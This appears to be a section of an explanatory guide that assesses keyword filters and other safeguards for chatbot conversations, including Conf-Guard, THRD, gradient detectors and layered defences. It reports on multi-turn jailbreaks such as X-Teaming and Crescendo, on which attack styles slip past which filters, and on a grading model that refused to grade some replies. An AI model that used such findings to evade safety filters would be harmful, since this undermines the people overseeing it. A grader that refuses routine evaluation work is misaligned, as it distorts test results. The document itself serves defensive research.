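| 0.38% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 6% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 95.5% |

The first rate is the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest system would have refused during a month when it ran without acting on its decisions. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower. The second rate is for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The last is Llama Guard's rate on harmless questions about sensitive topics, and would be much too high for ordinary conversation.

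If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, most of the conversations it interrupts are harmless. For example, if 1,000 of a million 20-reply conversations are attacks and the filter interrupts 95% of them, it interrupts 950 attacks and about 182,000 harmless conversations. About one in 190 interrupted conversations is then an attack. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless replies instead, it interrupts about 9,900 harmless conversations, and about one in 11 interrupted conversations is an attack. An operator who ends conversations or suspends accounts after a match needs to know what share of interrupted conversations are attacks, as well as what share of attacks the filter catches.

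However, false positives from a word list are unlikely to be independent. A nurse or a historian of the Second World War may use listed words in every conversation, while most people never do. If the same 1% average came from 5% of users whose replies matched 20% of the time, the filter would interrupt only about 5% of 20-reply conversations overall, fewer than if false positives were independent. But it would interrupt nearly 99% of that group's conversations, making the service almost unusable for them.

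### Conf-Guard and its guarantee

A filter can also use the whole conversation to decide when to end it. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a way to turn any running score into a rule for ending conversations, with a guarantee about the share of attacks it ends in time. The method is based on *conformal prediction*, a branch of statistics that uses past cases to set error limits without assuming a particular probability distribution.

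After every turn, a scoring function scores the conversation so far, with lower scores meaning more suspicion. If the score is at or below an adjustable threshold λ, the filter blocks the latest reply and ends the conversation.

To set λ, the operator collects attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. The filter would have stopped a given conversation in time if its score had reached λ at any point up to and including that reply. What matters for each conversation is therefore its lowest score up to that point. In an invented example, nine attacks have these lowest scores:

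1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.7, 5.2.

For *n* conversations and a target share γ, λ is the number at position (*n* + 1)γ in the sorted list, with the position rounded up if necessary. With nine conversations and a target of 80%, λ is the eighth number, 3.7.

If a new attacker's conversation scores 7.0, 5.1 and 3.3 after the first three replies, the filter withholds the third reply and closes the conversation. If that reply was the first harmful one, the attacker has received nothing harmful. The filter would do the same to a harmless conversation that scored 3.6 at some point.

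If the new attack is the same kind of conversation as the nine old ones, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten attacks are ranked by lowest score. In eight of those places, its lowest score is at most 3.7, so the filter has at least an 80% chance of stopping the attack in time.

The sample size limits what the operator can guarantee. With nine conversations, a 95% guarantee would require position 9.5, which doesn't exist, so the rule would have to end every conversation before the first reply. The operator needs at least 19 attacks to avoid this. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples. For independent attacks and a 90% target, the share that a particular threshold stops has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points with 60 calibration conversations, and 1.5 points with the 416 in one of the main experiments.

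"The same kind of conversation" means that the old and new conversations are *exchangeable*, so shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Turns within a conversation need not be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring testers picked at random from a pool. The exchangeability assumption fails if real attackers differ from the testers, or if they study the filter and change their approach in later conversations. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

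Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to a single conversation. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of success in each conversation has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmful replies the model gives in conversations that the filter fails to stop in time.

A filter could satisfy the guarantee by ending every conversation, so its usefulness depends on how often it ends harmless ones. The next table shows the share of attacks that still got a harmful reply past each filter when its threshold was set to wrongly end 5% of harmless conversations. Conf-Guard's scores combined the output of an existing safety classifier with a measure of how much a reply differed from a collection of harmless ones.

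| Source of the test conversations | Best classifier alone | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT models | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Written by Gemini models | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Human attacks and real harmless chats | 31.4% | 19.8% |

In the hardest test, which used human attackers and real users, one attack in five still succeeded. The 5% false-positive rate also applies to whole conversations. To match it in chats of 20 replies, a filter that checked each reply independently would need a false-positive rate of 0.26% per reply.

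The theorem works with any score, so an operator could in principle apply it to a keyword list by starting each conversation's score at zero and subtracting one for each listed word. If 30% of the calibration attacks reached their first harmful reply without using a listed word, their lowest score would be zero. A 90% guarantee would then require a threshold of zero, and the filter would end every conversation because they all start at that score.

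### Scores that build up over a conversation

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine the current message with suspicion left over from earlier turns. A language model rates each message *R* from 1 (low risk) to 5. Two further checks ask whether the conversation is heading somewhere harmful and whether the previous reply might help someone do harm. The total for the turn is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) · *H*,

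where *H* combines the results of those two checks. History counts in full when the current message looks harmless and not at all when the message already has the highest rating. If *H* is 3, a message rated 2 has a total of 4.25. THRD refuses anything above 3.5, so it would refuse this message, though it would answer the same one normally in a new chat. It also adds a penalty if the total has not fallen over three turns, and after one refusal it refuses everything else in the conversation.

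The check on replies runs after the user has received them, so it cannot withhold the first harmful reply and can only affect later turns. It would therefore count as an output monitor, not an output filter.

THRD cut the success rate of X-Teaming, the attack that the classifiers in *SoK* failed to stop, from 86.7% to 1.6% on one set of requests to Llama-3-8B and from 92.0% to 0.2% on another. With THRD, the rate was between 0.2% and 4.0% across both models and both multi-turn attacks that Ma and colleagues tried. The comparison with *SoK* is approximate because the two papers used different attacking models and scoring rules. Most of the benefit comes from recognising the attack, usually on the second turn, rather than from the rule of refusing everything after the first refusal. Without that rule, the 1.6% rose only to 5.2%.

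THRD is slow, adding about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, or between five and seven and a half minutes over 20 turns. With it, the two models wrongly refused 12.4% and 18.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 9.6% and 16.0% without it. Ma and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to single words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. They measured these refusals on single prompts, but in a real conversation one such mistake would also block every later message.

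More conversation history does not always help. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts, to conversations. GradSafe checks the model's *gradients* (the changes to its parameters that would make it more likely to comply) for a pattern typical of unsafe requests. The adapted version scores groups of consecutive user messages, excluding the model's replies, and keeps the highest score.

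The test used 537 attacks written by people and measured the AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when a language model had written the harmless conversations and 0.76 when they came from real users. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations wrongly flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, which may explain part of the gap.

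On real chats, scoring each message separately worked better (0.81) than scoring the full history (0.74). Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On a Qwen model, however, scoring the full history worked best, at 0.59, though every setting was close to guessing. Against successful Crescendo attacks on Llama, the three-message version had an AUC of 0.31, so it usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats.

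Even the best version on Llama caught only 51% of the human attacks while flagging 10% of harmless conversations. Conf-Guard's weaker result on real chats fits this pattern. A keyword list tested only on tidy, invented conversations could look equally good and then block much of what real users discuss.

### Adding a keyword layer to other defences

A filter that misses most attacks can still be worth having if it catches some that the other layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the share of attacks that get past two layers as

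*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares that get past each one alone and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs.

Suppose a word list misses 60% of harmful replies and a semantic filter misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 6% of harmful replies get past both. If the failures have a correlation of only 0.2, 8.9% do. At 0.27, the list misses everything the semantic filter misses, so it adds nothing. A modest correlation can thus make a weak filter nearly worthless beside a strong one. Yang's regular expressions for agents' actions came close to the independent case, while the request filter that Maiorano tested overlapped heavily with Gemini's own refusals.

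Alotaibi and Ahmed measured such overlaps for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, using optimised single prompts for 100 harmful requests. None of the seven was a keyword list, and the most similar was a rule that checked for odd-looking text.

In separate attacks on each safeguard, failures were highly correlated, at 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the guard model, a language model trained to classify harmful text. But two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore can't establish that any two safeguards share a weakness that makes them fail together more often than the attack alone would cause.

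Every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them. Four others, including the rule for odd-looking text, blocked between 0 and 30 and returned the unprotected model's answer to the rest. One of these four, a filter for improbable text, had blocked every prompt with a known garbled suffix but none written in fluent sentences.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
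|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model made no detectable change to the attack success rate but more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. These requests were on the same topics as the harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Estimates based on each layer alone were also too optimistic, at 47.3% for attacks getting past the six weaker layers and 60% for harmless requests refused with all seven in place. A word list that only blocks replies would not cause all of the extra refusals, since some came from layers that altered the prompt before the model answered.

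The guard model's advantage depended on the attack method. A second method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

### When the grader declines to answer

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found an error that could distort any test of a filter. The language model they used to grade the replies refused to grade 240 of 8,003. A second grader, from another developer, classified 167 of those 240 as successful attacks.

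Counting those refusals as harmless replies would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences under the strongest attack. The rate for the guard model would not have changed, because it had already blocked nearly everything the grader might have refused to grade. Weak defences would therefore have looked closer to the guard model than they were.

A test of a keyword filter could also err in the other direction. If the grader refuses to grade the most explicit replies, and those are also the ones with listed words, the unfiltered count will omit many replies that the list would have stopped, making the list's benefit look smaller than it is. Testers can avoid this by recording refusals to grade separately and sending those replies to another grader or a person. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's check, a human annotator agreed with the second grader on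 77% of the main-attack replies that the first grader had declined to grade.

### Keeping a list, and where to put it

Speed and price are good reasons to keep a word list, and they are often still decisive for customers without access to a model's internals. Predictability is another reason. When a word list blocks a reply, the operator can find the matching entry, delete it and confirm that the same reply now passes. A language model used as a filter may be less consistent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader, given the same prompt twice at its least random setting, changed its verdict on whether the reply was harmful in 4.7% of pairs. Some semantic filters explain their decisions, but *SoK* warns that the extra reasoning can contain errors and give attackers something new to exploit.

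However, an audit of the list shows only why the filter blocked something, not what it let through, and users rarely complain about harmful replies they wanted. An operator may take a log with thousands of matches as proof of protection, even if the model would have refused most of those requests anyway. This mistake is most dangerous if the operator then chooses a model that is easier to jailbreak or leaves out a semantic filter.

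Keyword filters are most useful for blocking known strings, such as secrets in a chatbot's instructions, because revealing the string is itself the harm. They are least useful on subjects that doctors, teachers and novelists discuss in the same words as attackers, since each added keyword catches slightly more attacks but also blocks more ordinary conversations.

An operator can reduce the overblocking by sending matched replies to a second check instead of blocking them. Cunningham and colleagues could set their first stage to flag far more traffic than they would refuse, because a better classifier made the final decision. A word list could serve as the first stage for an operator who can't use a probe. If it matched 5% of replies, sending only those to o3 would cut the bill for a million replies from $9,600 to $480, and o3 could let the history lesson through. But a harmful reply without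 a listed word would never reach o3, so the combination could catch no more than the list alone. To catch paraphrases as well, the operator has to run the semantic filter on every reply and keep the list for strings that must never appear.
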